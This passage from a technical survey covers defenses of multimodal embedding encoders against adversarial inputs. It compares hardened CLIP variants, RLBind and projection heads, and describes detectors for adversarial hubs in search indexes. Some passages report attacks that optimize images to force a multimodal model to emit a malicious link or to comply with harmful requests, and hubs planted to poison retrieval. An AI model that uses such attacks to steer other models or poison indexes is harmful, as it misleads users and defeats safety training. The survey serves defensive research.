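Most later fine-tuning methods improve the text that guides training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses richer descriptions than class templates. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) shows that perturbations optimized against a single template may stop working when several descriptions of the class replace it. Training on such perturbations makes the encoder less robust, so richer descriptions can help. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that class labels differ too much from CLIP's pretraining data, and uses a training process closer to pretraining.

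The gains over FARE are modest. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports 2.5% higher clean accuracy on average over 15 datasets, in a comparison at only 1/255. Using a larger network reduces the loss of clean accuracy more. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE at 2/255 to a ViT-H/14 encoder, and clean ImageNet accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 48.4%, hardly better than the 47.6% of the smaller ViT-L/14. An even larger encoder, ViT-g/14, reached only 41.8%, possibly because it was trained with smaller batches.

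The biggest improvement came from training the image encoder adversarially throughout. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called ΔCLIP from scratch on perturbed images from DataComp-1B, a dataset of about a billion captioned images from the web. To save computation, they started with small images and two PGD steps, then increased the image size and the number of steps in two further stages. Their table includes results on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that classifiers often mislabel, and on text-to-image search with MS COCO.

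| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: 4/255 | ImageNet-A: clean | COCO search, R@1: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, larger input) | 77% | 0% | 78% | 37% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75% | 43% | 20% | 28% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 71% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| ΔCLIP | 75% | 60% | 46% | 49% |

ΔCLIP is a larger network than the others, takes larger images than TeCoA and FARE, and was trained on different data with partly machine-written captions, so adversarial training can't account for the whole difference. It also takes far more computation to train. Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training often needs 5 to 10 times as much additional computation, and here that applies to a full training run. An operator who can download the finished encoder avoids this computation.

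*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that needs less compute. It starts with image encoders that already had large-scale adversarial training and fits a linear map from their embeddings to CLIP's. Two of these, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, were more robust than the other hardened encoders in the comparison, although the test again used perturbations of only 1/255.

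### Larger perturbations and chosen texts

Illusions usually have a bound of 16/255, four times the largest bound in the tables above. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested encoders inside the LLaVA model at up to 8/255. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA averaged 58 over three benchmarks on clean images and 17 at 8/255. With FARE, it averaged 55 and 28, and with a large adversarially trained encoder, 54 and 32. The hardened encoders still help at 8/255, but even with them LLaVA loses roughly half its score.

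These attacks were only meant to make the answers worse. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to output one of six exact sentences, such as a link to a malicious website, using 10,000 optimization steps on each of 25 images per sentence. With ordinary CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded, even at 2/255. With TeCoA or FARE trained at 4/255, none succeeded at 4/255. But forcing an exact sentence is a much stricter goal than creating an illusion, because the attacker has to control every word.

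In another test from the same study, the attacker optimized an image at 16/255 to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when the image was clean and 24 when it was adversarial. With FARE, the number rose only from 13 to 15. At 64/255, LLaVA complied with 23 requests with FARE and 36 with ordinary CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that the test is preliminary and may overestimate robustness.

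*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on illusions. Yang and Zhou optimized images toward the text of a wrong class and away from that of the true class, using 300 image-target pairs for each encoder and bound. The three encoders in the table below are ViT-B/32s, a smaller type. The main attack took 20 steps, and a separate test used 100 steps of PGD. A ResNet-50 that was not used in the optimization then classified the attacked images.

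| | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the target at 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Alignment at 16/255 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Alignment at 16/255, 100 steps of PGD | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Alignment at 64/255 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Target in ResNet-50's top five labels, 16/255 | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| Target in ResNet-50's top five labels, 64/255 | 1% | 19% | 29% |

At 16/255, fine-tuning lowers the alignment but is far from preventing it. Yang and Zhou don't report a success rate for zero-shot classification or an alignment for genuine pairs. If genuine pairs in FARE have an alignment of around 0.29, as in ImageBind, then 0.43 is probably enough to change the label. TeCoA's lower figures don't show that it is safer, because its training can shift all the cosines at once. The attack was also fairly weak compared with the illusions on ImageBind, which took up to 7,500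 steps. On the other hand, TeCoA's training bound was only 1/255, and Yang and Zhou could not confirm whether their copy of FARE was trained at 1/255 or 4/255. A large encoder trained at 4/255 could do better.

The ResNet-50 results show that hardening an encoder changes the kind of perturbation an attacker needs. A perturbation that fools ordinary CLIP has almost no effect on another network, but one that fools a hardened encoder often contains recognizable features of the target. These features may make the perturbation easier for people to notice, although Yang and Zhou did not test that. Images made to fool hardened encoders also transfer better, so attackers can use these encoders as substitutes for ones they can't access.

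### Search and hubs

There is less evidence on retrieval. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested text-to-image search on MS COCO, but the attacker changed only one or two characters of the query, not the images. They mention earlier work that tested robust encoders as retrieval-based filters against altered images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests attacks on both images and texts. When the attacker perturbed them separately, TeCoA's retrieval scores were between 8% and 36% on one dataset and between 3% and 13% on another, depending on the direction of the search and the number of results counted. These attacks lower the rank of correct matches rather than making one item appear across many queries.

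No published work appears to have tested an adversarial hub against TeCoA, FARE or ΔCLIP. A rough calculation suggests that hubs could be easier to stop than illusions. In ImageBind, queries have an average cosine similarity of 0.454 with the center of all queries, and a correct image has a similarity of 0.31 with its caption. To match that 0.31 for the average query, a hub needs a similarity of about 0.31/0.454 = 0.68 with the center. Yang and Zhou's stronger attack on FARE reached only 0.43 with single texts at 16/255. If the center is no easier to reach than a single text, a hub at that bound would score below most correct images. But the calculation combines measurements from two encoders, and texts may be more tightly clustered in CLIP than in ImageBind, which would help the attacker.

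### Do hardened embeddings lose fine distinctions?

Zhang and colleagues doubt adversarial training partly because, they argue, some tasks depend on differences smaller than γ, the largest distance that an allowed perturbation can move an embedding. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial contrastive training lowered accuracy even on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes are fairly broad, and they expect worse results for encoders that align some kinds of input only indirectly.

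The argument about γ applies most clearly to attacked images. If the embeddings of two car models are less than γ apart, an attacker may be able to move the embedding of a photograph of one onto that of the other, but an encoder can still distinguish the clean photographs. FARE's results fit this. Trained at 4/255, it correctly labels 64% of clean car photographs but only 13% of those attacked at 4/255. On STL-10, whose ten classes are very different, the figures are 96% and 74%.

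Clean accuracy also falls, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. It drops from 78% with ordinary CLIP to 64% with FARE on cars, from 95% to 78% on CIFAR-10, and from 63% to 18% on satellite images, where fine texture probably matters a lot. Training at 2/255 limits the loss on cars to seven points, but accuracy on satellite images is still only 25%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a robust version of CLIP was also less accurate than the ordinary one on difficult natural images, with 34% accuracy on ImageNet-A.

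Later encoders weaken the objection. ΔCLIP ranks the correct COCO image first for 49% of captions, compared with 37% for ordinary CLIP, and Wang and colleagues report that its accuracy under attack on car photographs is about 70 points higher than that of earlier robust encoders. It does worse than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet-A, but so does an ordinary CLIP model trained on another web collection, which scores 47%. The training data may therefore explain much of that gap. Without an ordinary encoder of the same size trained on the same data, we can't tell how much accuracy ΔCLIP gave up for robustness. Still, the results show that a hardened encoder can be good enough for fine-grained search.

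### What a certificate for embeddings would need

A robustness certificate for an embedding would be a mathematical proof that any two inputs within distance δ of each other have embeddings within distance γ of each other. Zhang and colleagues object that certified robustness is defined for classifiers, which have a fixed task, while an embedding has to serve tasks nobody has specified yet. They knew of no multi-modal embedding that used certified robustness.

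Schlarmann and colleagues use a theorem to compare the original and fine-tuned embeddings of the same image, but its proof works for any two vectors. If an embedding of length R moves by at most r, its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most 2r/R. A proven limit on r would therefore limit the change in similarity for every possible text. It would not limit the change in a captioning model's or image generator's output, which could still be large after a small change in the embedding.

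The formula also underestimates how far the embedding can move before the label changes. In the three-number example, the dog sentence's cosine is 0.26 higher than the car sentence's. Both cosines could change by 2r/7, so the theorem guarantees the label only if r is below 0.45, although the label is actually safe up to 2.1. FARE provides no proven value of r, because its training only reduces the largest movement that PGD happens to find.

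Zhang and colleagues also object that no single δ works (see the first section). If δ is too small, attackers can use larger perturbations. If δ is too large, the encoder has to give similar embeddings to images with different meanings, which is known as excessive invariance.

Yang and Zhou's measurements suggest that the conflict is small at low bounds. At 4/255, ResNet-50 put the target among its top five labels for at most 1% of attacked images, whichever encoder the attacker had used, so an encoder that ignores such changes loses little real content. At 64/255, the share was 29% for attacks made using TeCoA, and an encoder that ignored all changes of that size would miss features that another network can recognize. A limit of 4/255 or 8/255 is therefore reasonable for training, although it can't separate harmless changes from meaningful ones in every case. It doesn't guarantee protection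 against attackers who shift whole regions of an image by more than the limit, as the low-frequency attacks on DiffPure can.

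## Hardening encoders that join image, sound, video and other inputs

TeCoA and FARE harden CLIP's image encoder, but models such as ImageBind also accept sounds, videos and thermal images. An attacker can choose whichever input is easiest to manipulate. Two methods from 2025 try to protect these other inputs. The first adds a small network after each encoder. Its published robustness scores are probably far too high, because the attacks used to test it did not take that network into account. The second, RLBind, retrains the encoders. It appears to protect images and video, but sounds remain almost as easy to attack as before.

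### Why a robust image encoder is not enough

ImageBind has a separate network for each kind of input, so retraining the image network doesn't change how the model embeds a sound. Zhang and colleagues found sounds easy to attack. On AudioCLIP, changes of at most 0.005 gave recordings the attacker's label 93% of the time. In a caption search with ImageBind, recordings changed by at most 0.05 retrieved the attacker's caption first in 99% of cases. Their average alignment with that caption was 0.86, compared with 0.21 for genuine pairs. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) simultaneously runs the same kind of attack on four versions of CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound.

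Perturbed sounds can also affect how a model uses its other inputs. *SoundBreak* (2026) includes an attack that changes only the sound and is designed to reduce the model's attention to the picture. If the attack works, a robust image encoder offers little protection. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that in models that fuse their inputs in one network, adversarial training on one kind of input can make the model more vulnerable through another. Separate encoders should avoid this problem because training one does not change the others' weights.

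Shared spaces also differ in their anchor, the kind of embedding that training uses as a reference for the rest:

- ImageBind matches every other kind of input to images.
- LanguageBind keeps a text encoder fixed and matches images, videos, sounds, depth maps and thermal images to text.
- UniBind uses a large language model to write descriptions, and matches every kind of input to centers computed from their embeddings.

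The anchor affects how easily a defender can harden the model. Retraining ImageBind's image encoder moves the anchor, so sounds may match images less well even though the sound encoder hasn't changed. LanguageBind's text embeddings stay in place, so a defender can harden each of the other encoders separately.

None of the three models is robust without a defense. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, tested them with AutoAttack. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, accuracy on ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds in 50 classes, fell from 71% to 8% for UniBind, from 57% to 7% for ImageBind and from 95% to 11% for LanguageBind. UniBind's accuracy on 3D point clouds fell from 72% to zero.

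### A small trained network after each frozen encoder

Liao and colleagues' defense keeps the encoders and class centers frozen and trains a small network, called a projection head, for each kind of input. The head takes the encoder's embedding and returns a corrected one. Here φ is the encoder, h is the head, x is a clean input and x̂ is its attacked version. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, the head learns to copy clean embeddings by minimizing ‖h(φ(x)) − φ(x)‖². Call the result h₁. In the second stage, the head trains on attacked inputs with one of three losses:

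- The distance loss, ‖h(φ(x̂)) − h₁(φ(x))‖², pulls the corrected embedding toward the clean one. This is FARE's idea applied to the head.
- The cross-entropy loss rewards a corrected embedding for lying closer to the right class center than to the others, as TeCoA does with class sentences.
- The contrastive loss pulls together clean and attacked inputs of the same class and pushes different classes apart.

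A less compute-intensive variant uses LoRA, which freezes the head's weights and trains only a small correction to them. The heads contain less than 1% of the model's parameters, and most took under three hours to train on one consumer graphics card, though the video head took about 16 hours.

The tests covered images, videos, point clouds, thermal images, sounds and recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness at each pixel. They did not cover depth maps. Liao and colleagues report results with trained heads only for UniBind. The attacks had bounds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Any wrong label counted as a success, so the tests don't measure illusions aimed at a chosen text. The table gives accuracy on clean inputs before the arrow and accuracy under attack at 8/255 after it.

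| Input (dataset) | No head | Distance loss | Cross-entropy loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 83 → 0% | 74 → 3% | 64 → 5% | 83 → 5% |
| Images (Places365) | 39 → 0% | 35 → 6% | 35 → 12% | 37 → 7% |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 35 → 14% | 38 → 19% | 63 → 62% | 44 → 34% |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74 → 13% | 75 → 35% | 51 → 49% | 73 → 30% |
| Event camera (N-ImageNet) | 13 → 3% | 13 → 5% | 14 → 11% | 15 → 10% |
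| Point clouds (ModelNet40) | 72 → 0% | 48 → 49% | 31 → 62% | 50 → 35% |
| Thermal images (LLVIP) | 73 → 0% | 63 → 75% | 75 → 99% | 84 → 18% |
| Sounds (ESC-50) | 71 → 2% | 20 → 31% | 40 → 48% | 64 → 15% |

### Why some scores are higher under attack

With the cross-entropy loss, accuracy on point clouds is 31% without an attack, and 53%, 60% and 62% under attacks bounded at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Accuracy can't rise this way under an effective attack, because a larger bound still allows every smaller change, including no change. Liao and colleagues therefore probably optimized the attacks against UniBind without the head. They prepared their training attacks in advance, and the test attacks seem to have had the same weakness.

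On thermal images, the cross-entropy head has probably learned to recognize attacked embeddings and reverse their labels. This dataset has only two classes, people and background. Without a head, UniBind labels 8.9%, 1.6% and 0.2% of attacked images correctly at the three bounds, so swapping its two answers would give 91.1%, 98.4% and 99.8%. The head scores 93.0%, 97.6% and 98.6%. It can't be swapping every answer, because that would give only 27% on clean images, where it scores 75%. ATAC benefited from a similar leak of label information. The sound results also fit this explanation, since with the cross-entropy head, sounds attacked at 8/255 are closer to the correct class center than clean sounds are, with an average cosine of 0.53 compared with 0.45.

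An attacker who knows about the head can optimize the input through both networks. The head is small and has exact gradients, so this takes hardly more computation than the original attack. Even a better-trained head would receive only the embedding, so if a perturbed photograph of a dog has the same embedding as a real photograph of a car, the head has to return the same vector for both. It can correct only attacks whose embeddings differ from natural ones. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen encoder may not be enough if an attack corrupts the embedding badly.

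The contrastive loss produces more believable scores, which mostly fall as the bound rises. But accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255 is only 5%, and an attack on the head would presumably lower it further.

### RLBind: restoring the match with text

*RLBind* (Lu, 2025) trains LanguageBind's own encoders, except the text encoder, instead of adding a network after them. The first stage trains each encoder with FARE's loss, which keeps the embeddings of perturbed inputs close to the original encoder's embeddings of the clean inputs. This makes the encoders more robust, but their embeddings then align less well with those of the text encoder.

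The second stage repairs the match using labelled examples. For each class c, it computes a score s_c, the dot product of the input's embedding with the embedding of the class's text. The loss is

cross-entropy on the clean input + cross-entropy on the attacked input + λ · (1/C) Σ_c (s_c(clean) − s_c(attacked))²

where C is the number of classes. The cross-entropy terms reward correct labels, and the last term keeps the scores for all classes stable under attack.

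In the three-number example, the dog photograph (6, 3, −2) has a score of 10 with the dog text (3, 0, 4) and 1 with the car text (0, 3, 4). If an attack moves the photograph to (4.5, 4.5, −2), both scores become 5.5. Each score has changed by 4.5, so the last term is 20.25 before multiplying by λ. But if the attack moves the photograph to (2, −1, 1), the scores stay at 10 and 1, and the term is zero even though the embedding has moved by 6.4, almost its original length of 7.

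This gap matters for illusions because the second stage penalizes only movement that changes the score of a listed class. The 1,000 ImageNet classes cover a great many directions, but the two thermal classes cover only two out of hundreds, so an attacker could move a thermal image toward some other text without increasing this loss. The first stage penalizes movement in every direction, though the second stage may undo some of that protection.

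Lu tested RLBind with APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows the encoders trained at 4/255. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255.

| Input | LanguageBind | After stage 1 (FARE) | After stage 2 (RLBind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 74 → 9 → 3% | 76 → 38 → 21% | 77 → 52 → 33% |
| Sounds | 95 → 19 → 14% | 84 → 26 → 15% | 93 → 34 → 18% |
| Thermal images | 82 → 24 → 21% | 63 → 49 → 49% | 85 → 85 → 85% |
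| Video | 43 → 1 → 0% | 32 → 27 → 24% | 52 → 39 → 33% |

The image and video results look like real robustness because accuracy falls as the perturbation bound rises, and clean accuracy is always higher than accuracy under attack. However, Lu doesn't explicitly say that the test attacks used the final weights, and those attacks had no chosen target in another kind of input.

The attacks may also have been fairly weak. On LanguageBind without a defense, Lu's attack at 4/255 reduced accuracy on sounds to 14%, while Liao and colleagues' AutoAttack reduced it to 4% on the same dataset. RLBind's 18% is therefore little evidence of protection. Training at 2/255 instead of 4/255 raised accuracy on sounds from 34% to 41% under attacks at 2/255, but accuracy under attacks at 4/255 stayed at 18%. An attacker who can upload either a picture or a recording would choose the recording.

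The thermal result is even less reliable. Lu evaluated the second stage on ten examples per class, or about 20 images for two classes. A score of 85% would then be 17 correct out of 20, and the 90% reported for training at 2/255 would be 18. With 18 correct, the true accuracy could be from about 68% to 99%. The video scores are consistent with a sample of 190 clips, which would give a margin of error of about seven points.

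Most of these encoders were trained with LoRA to save computation, which made them much less robust. When Lu trained all the image encoder's weights, the first stage alone kept 49% accuracy at 4/255, more than both stages together with LoRA. Adding the second stage raised it to 57%, with 83% on clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues measured only 33% for FARE on ImageNet with the same type of network, another sign that Lu's attack may have been mild. An operator who wants a robust image encoder should still prefer full training to LoRA if the hardware allows it.

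### Testing the 2024 prediction about clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training to significantly degrade downstream accuracy, and the results of RLBind's first stage partly fit that expectation. Training at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by 11 points on sounds and video and by 19 on thermal images, but raised it by 2 on images. After the second stage, accuracy was higher than LanguageBind's original accuracy on images and video, and only 2 points lower on sounds.

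The comparison favors RLBind because its second stage trains on labels from the test datasets, while the original LanguageBind did not. Lu's experiments with the loss allow a fairer comparison. Clean accuracy reached 80% when the second stage used only clean images and their labels. Training for robustness with the full loss lowered it to 75% at 2/255 and 77% at 4/255.

Liao and colleagues' heads had more varied effects on clean accuracy. The contrastive loss lowered it by 1 point on average over the eight datasets, but by 22 points on point clouds and 7 on sounds. The cross-entropy loss lowered it by 11 points on average, as a 28-point gain on MSR-VTT videos partly offset drops of 41 points on point clouds and 31 on sounds. With LoRA, the cross-entropy head kept clean accuracy on sounds at 71%, but its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was then just 2%.

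Zhang and colleagues' prediction now looks too pessimistic for image and video classification with LanguageBind, which aligns every input directly with text. Their reasons for it were strongest for encoders like ImageBind, which aligns sounds with text only through images, but neither method has been used to harden ImageBind. The prediction is also untested for search. Liao and colleagues say their method preserves retrieval performance, but they publish results only for classification.

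### What happens to stored vectors

Liao and colleagues say their method is compatible with existing models because the encoders and centers don't change. Neither they nor Lu discusses search indexes, but each method's design largely determines what an operator has to do.

With a projection head, the operator can update an existing index by passing every stored vector through the head. This needs neither the original files nor the encoder, because the head takes the old embeddings as input. The update would take very little compute, but there is only weak evidence that it would stop an attacker.

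As with TeCoA and FARE, an operator who switches to RLBind can keep the stored text vectors but has to re-embed everything else, which for RLBind includes sounds and videos. Old image vectors still work in text searches, so an index could mix old and new vectors for a while if their scores are comparable. But the old vectors have no added protection, and a hub already in the index stays there until the operator re-embeds it.

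Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, studied this kind of change in text and code search. They found that reusing an old index only postpones the work of encoding every item with the new model, which an operator must do before retiring the index. An adapter such as *Drift-Adapter* (2025) can postpone this work by translating the new model's queries into the old space, so that the old index can keep serving. In most of Zhao and colleagues' tests, adapters gave worse results than keeping the old model. An adapter also would not defend against hubs, since the search would still use the hubs' old vectors.

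Another approach uses the old index to retrieve candidates for each query. The system encodes any candidates without new vectors, ranks all the candidates with the new model, and encodes the remaining items in the background. In one upgrade of an index with a million passages, the system had encoded 26% of the passages by the time it had served the test queries, and recall was within 0.0023 of the new model's.

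Although Zhao and colleagues did not study attacks, this approach should re-encode hubs early. If an item appears in a share P of the candidate lists, the chance that it has not been re-encoded after m queries is (1 − P)ᵐ. The ImageBind hub described earlier was in the top ten for 99% of queries, so the first query would almost certainly trigger its re-encoding. In an index of a million items with 50 candidates per query, an item with average exposure has a P of 0.00005 and a 70% chance of keeping its old vector after 7,000 queries. An illusion aimed at a rarely searched text could stay in the index until the background process reached it. In either case, re-encoding helps only if the hardened encoder resists the perturbation.

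A model can also keep its parts separate from the start. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) adds sound to a model that already embeds text, images and video, without changing the existing text and image vectors. Its training pairs sounds only with text, but the sounds also end up near matching images. An operator could in principle harden the sound part of such a model without changing an image index, though nobody appears to have tried it.

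### Whether downstream models need retraining

Zero-shot classification and text search need no retraining, because they only compare embeddings with texts. Captioning models and image generators may need it, because they learned from the original encoder's embeddings. FARE's loss keeps clean embeddings close to the original ones, but RLBind's second stage has no term that does so. The cross-entropy heads move clean embeddings considerably. For MSR-VTT videos, the average cosine with the correct class center rises from 0.28 to 0.52. Sawai and Zhou found that a captioning model can fail when an embedding moves out of the region the model was trained on, so the same might happen here. Neither Lu nor Liao and colleagues tested a captioning model or a generator.

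*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* suggests that keeping an image encoder compatible with an existing model limits its robustness. It compared encoders designed to stay close to CLIP, such as FARE, with encoders that had large-scale adversarial pretraining and no such restriction. LLaVA has to be retrained to use the second group. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the average captioning score was 13 with FARE and 42 with an unrestricted encoder of the same size, compared with 88 and 96 without an attack. The pretraining probably explains much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining LLaVA.

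An operator would gain far more from switching to a robust encoder than from adversarially training the downstream model. When the same study adversarially trained LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the average captioning score on clean images fell from 100 to 55, and the score under the strongest attack was zero. With a robust encoder, the same kind of training raised the score under attack from 42 to 44 and lowered the clean score from 96 to 92.

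### Newer methods that have not reached sound or video

No work published in 2026 appears to extend RLBind or the calibration method to newer multi-input encoders, but research on images and text has continued. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one network with TeCoA's objective and another with FARE's, lets each learn from the other, and combines their weights. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that robustness and clean accuracy depend partly on different layers of a fine-tuned model. Its R-Adapt method uses this finding to improve robustness on 18 benchmarks with little loss of accuracy on clean images. LanguageBind's other encoders are also vision transformers, so both ideas could be tried on sound and video.

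*Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) trains a speech encoder to match the text embeddings of the same words, then fine-tunes a translation model using only adversarial text embeddings. If the resulting robustness carries over to speech, the defender doesn't need to generate attacked recordings during training. However, the method was designed for speech translation, and sounds such as barking or engine noise have no word-by-word transcript to align with.

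Operators have fewer choices with commercial services. According to *Embeddings*, in Google's developer documentation, the gemini-embedding-2 model maps text, images, video, audio and documents into one space. Customers receive vectors through an interface and can't fine-tune the encoder as Lu did. They can still screen or purify files before sending them, and inspect the returned vectors.

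## Finding hubs by counting the queries they attract

An operator who can't retrain the encoder or purify every upload can look for hubs in the index, because a hub only works if it appears in the results of many searches. The operator runs a large sample of queries, counts how often each item comes back, and inspects the items with unusually high counts. This requires only the stored vectors and some queries, so it also works with a commercial encoder whose weights are secret.

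### What the count measures

If each search returns k of the N items in an index, the average item appears in k/N of searches. For MS COCO, with 5,000 images and ten results per search, that is 0.2%. The ImageBind hub from the first section was in the top ten for 99% of queries, about 500 times the average. Weaker hubs also stand out. Zhang and colleagues made hubs with only query access to ImageBind that reached the top ten for 15% of queries, and hubs optimized to survive common image transformations still came first for 24.6%.

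An attacker who knows about the count can't easily get around it, because it measures what the attacker is trying to achieve. Many other defenses look for a side effect of the attack, such as an unstable embedding, which a better attack may not have. If a hub appears for a share p of real queries, it will appear for about the same share of a fresh random sample. The chance that it never appears in m sampled queries is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is 0.004% for p = 1% and m = 1,000. This argument fails if the sample doesn't resemble what users ask, or if the attacker knows the sampled queries and avoids them. An operator should therefore keep the sample secret and replace it from time to time.

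Counting more than the first result also helps. Zhang and colleagues used an OpenCLIP encoder to search 200 bird photographs, with other bird photographs as queries. An adversarial hub came first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub, but it appeared in the top ten for 91% of queries, compared with 5% for the average photograph.

### Distance from the median

To decide which counts are unusual, an operator might use the mean and the standard deviation, but a strong hub inflates both. Suppose seven items have 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 95 hits. The mean is 15.9 and the standard deviation 32.3, so the hub is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The robust z-score avoids this by using medians:

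z = (h − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

where h is an item's hub rate (the share of sample queries that return it) and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of all the distances from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to ordinary standard deviations when the data follow a normal distribution. In the example, the median is 3 hits and the MAD is 1, so the hub's score is 92/1.4826 = 62.

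### Cisco's detector

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, built an open-source scanner for Cisco around this score. The scanner makes queries from randomly chosen items in the index and from the centers of item clusters, and can add real user queries if the operator has them. In the tests, it ran 10,000 queries with 20 results each. Hits near the top of the results count for more.

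The robust z-score of the hub rate has the largest weight in an item's final score (1.0). A check for cluster spread (0.3) measures whether an item's hits come from unrelated subjects. The scanner sorts the queries into C clusters, finds the share p_c of the item's hits that come from each, and computes

spread = −Σ p_c · log p_c / log C

An item's spread is 1 if its hits are evenly divided among the clusters and 0 if they all come from one. With four clusters, an item with 25 hits from each has a spread of 1, while an item with 97, 1, 1 and 1 has a spread of 0.12. Hubs aimed at all queries had a spread of 0.92, compared with 0.06 for hubs aimed at one subject.

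A stability check (0.2) adds random noise to the queries and measures what share of its hits an item keeps. Items in the middle of the query region should keep most of their hits. The published test of this check is hard to interpret. The hits of hubs made by gradient ascent changed by less than 4%, while those of hubs made by averaging item embeddings changed by up to 68%. Habler and colleagues conclude that the check catches the fragile hubs, but the score rises with stability, so fragile hubs should look less suspicious. The test also used noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 per number, 15 times the default. For a 512-number embedding of length 1, that noise has a length of about 3.4, so little of the original query remains.

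The cross-modal check (0.5) counts only hits where the query and the item differ in modality, such as a text query that returns an image, and computes a robust z-score from that count. In a pure text-to-image search, every hit is cross-modal, so the check adds no information beyond the hub rate. It should be more useful in a mixed index, where the modality gap makes text queries return mostly texts. An image that keeps appearing among them would stand out. Habler and colleagues did not publish a separate test of this check.

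### Ten planted hubs

The main tests planted ten hubs among about 5,000 items, once in a collection of food photographs (Food-101) and once in MS COCO. Nine of the ten highest-scoring items (0.2% of the collection) were hubs. The top twenty (0.4%) included all ten hubs and ten false alarms. In a collection of financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs. Because the main tests used only ten hubs per collection, finding nine of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 55% to almost 100%.

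The hub rate contributes most to detection. On Food-101, it found eight of the ten hubs by itself at 0.2%, and all ten when combined with cluster spread. The full set of checks found nine, so the other checks may have added more noise than information, although a difference of one hub could be chance.

Habler and colleagues made these hubs by searching all vectors of length 1 for those closest to the target queries, without perturbing an image or checking whether any real image has such an embedding. This probably makes little difference for hubs aimed at all queries, because perturbed images also reach the top ten almost every time. The search also did not account for the detector, which matters more. An attacker who knows that the detector counts queries would try to make a hub that attracts fewer of them, a case Habler and colleagues leave to future work.

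They also ran the scanner on a million web passages from the MS MARCO collection, with no planted hubs. The score was below 5.0 for 99.9% of passages and below 10 for all of them, while planted hubs in the other tests scored 13 to 17. A threshold of 10 would have raised no false alarms. But this comparison assumes that scores are comparable between small and large indexes. If the scan again used 10,000 queries with 20 results each, it produced 200,000 hits, so at least 800,000 passages had none. The median and the MAD are then both zero, so the robust z-score, which divides by the MAD, needs a minimum value for it. An operator of a large index would have to choose that minimum carefully or run many more queries.

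Counting becomes less reliable when an attacker plants many hubs. The hub rate separated hubs from normal items perfectly when hubs made up at most 2% of the collection. At 30%, the ROC-AUC averaged 82% over five collections and was only 62% for program code. Habler and colleagues attribute this drop to a shift in the baseline, but the hubs also displace each other from the search results. In an index of 5,000 items, 1,500 hubs share 20 places per search, so each appears for at most 1.3% of queries on average, compared with 0.4% for an average item.

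Once the scanner flags an item, the operator can delete it, quarantine it or lower its rank. In Cisco's announcement of the tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content.

### Checking items before they enter the index

A periodic scan leaves a hub in the search results until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, apply the count earlier, after the system has encoded an item but before searches can return it. Their admission gate keeps a fixed set of M sample queries, called sentinels. For each sentinel qⱼ it stores a threshold τⱼ, the cosine similarity of the k-th best match in the current index. A new item d would enter that sentinel's top k only if its own similarity were higher, so its hub score is

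h(d) = (1/M) · (number of sentinels with cos(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ)

The gate admits the item if h(d) is below a limit θ and quarantines it otherwise.

Suppose the dog and car sentences in the three-number example from the first section are the only sentinels, k is 1, and each sentence's best match in the index has a cosine of 0.29. A hub pointing at (0.3, 0.3, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.91 with both sentences, so its score is 1. A new dog photograph has a cosine of 0.35 with the dog sentence and 0.03 with the car sentence, so its score is 0.5.

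The main test used 100,000 passages on finance and medicine, 5,571 sentinels and k = 10. Pathak and Sharma set θ so that the gate would flag 1% of ordinary documents, which gave a limit of 0.07%. This is about seven times the average item's score of 10/100,000, or 0.01%, but the gate still quarantines a document that enters the top ten for only about four of the 5,571 sentinels. The gate caught all 24 universal hubs. It flagged 1.2% of random documents and 1.1% of general ones, such as definitions and overviews, which one might expect to match many queries.

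Like Cisco's tests, this one used freely optimized vectors. Pathak and Sharma also used the gradient to choose word swaps, building actual texts whose embeddings came close to such vectors. The gate caught an average of 91% of these hubs over five runs, and 79% in the worst run.

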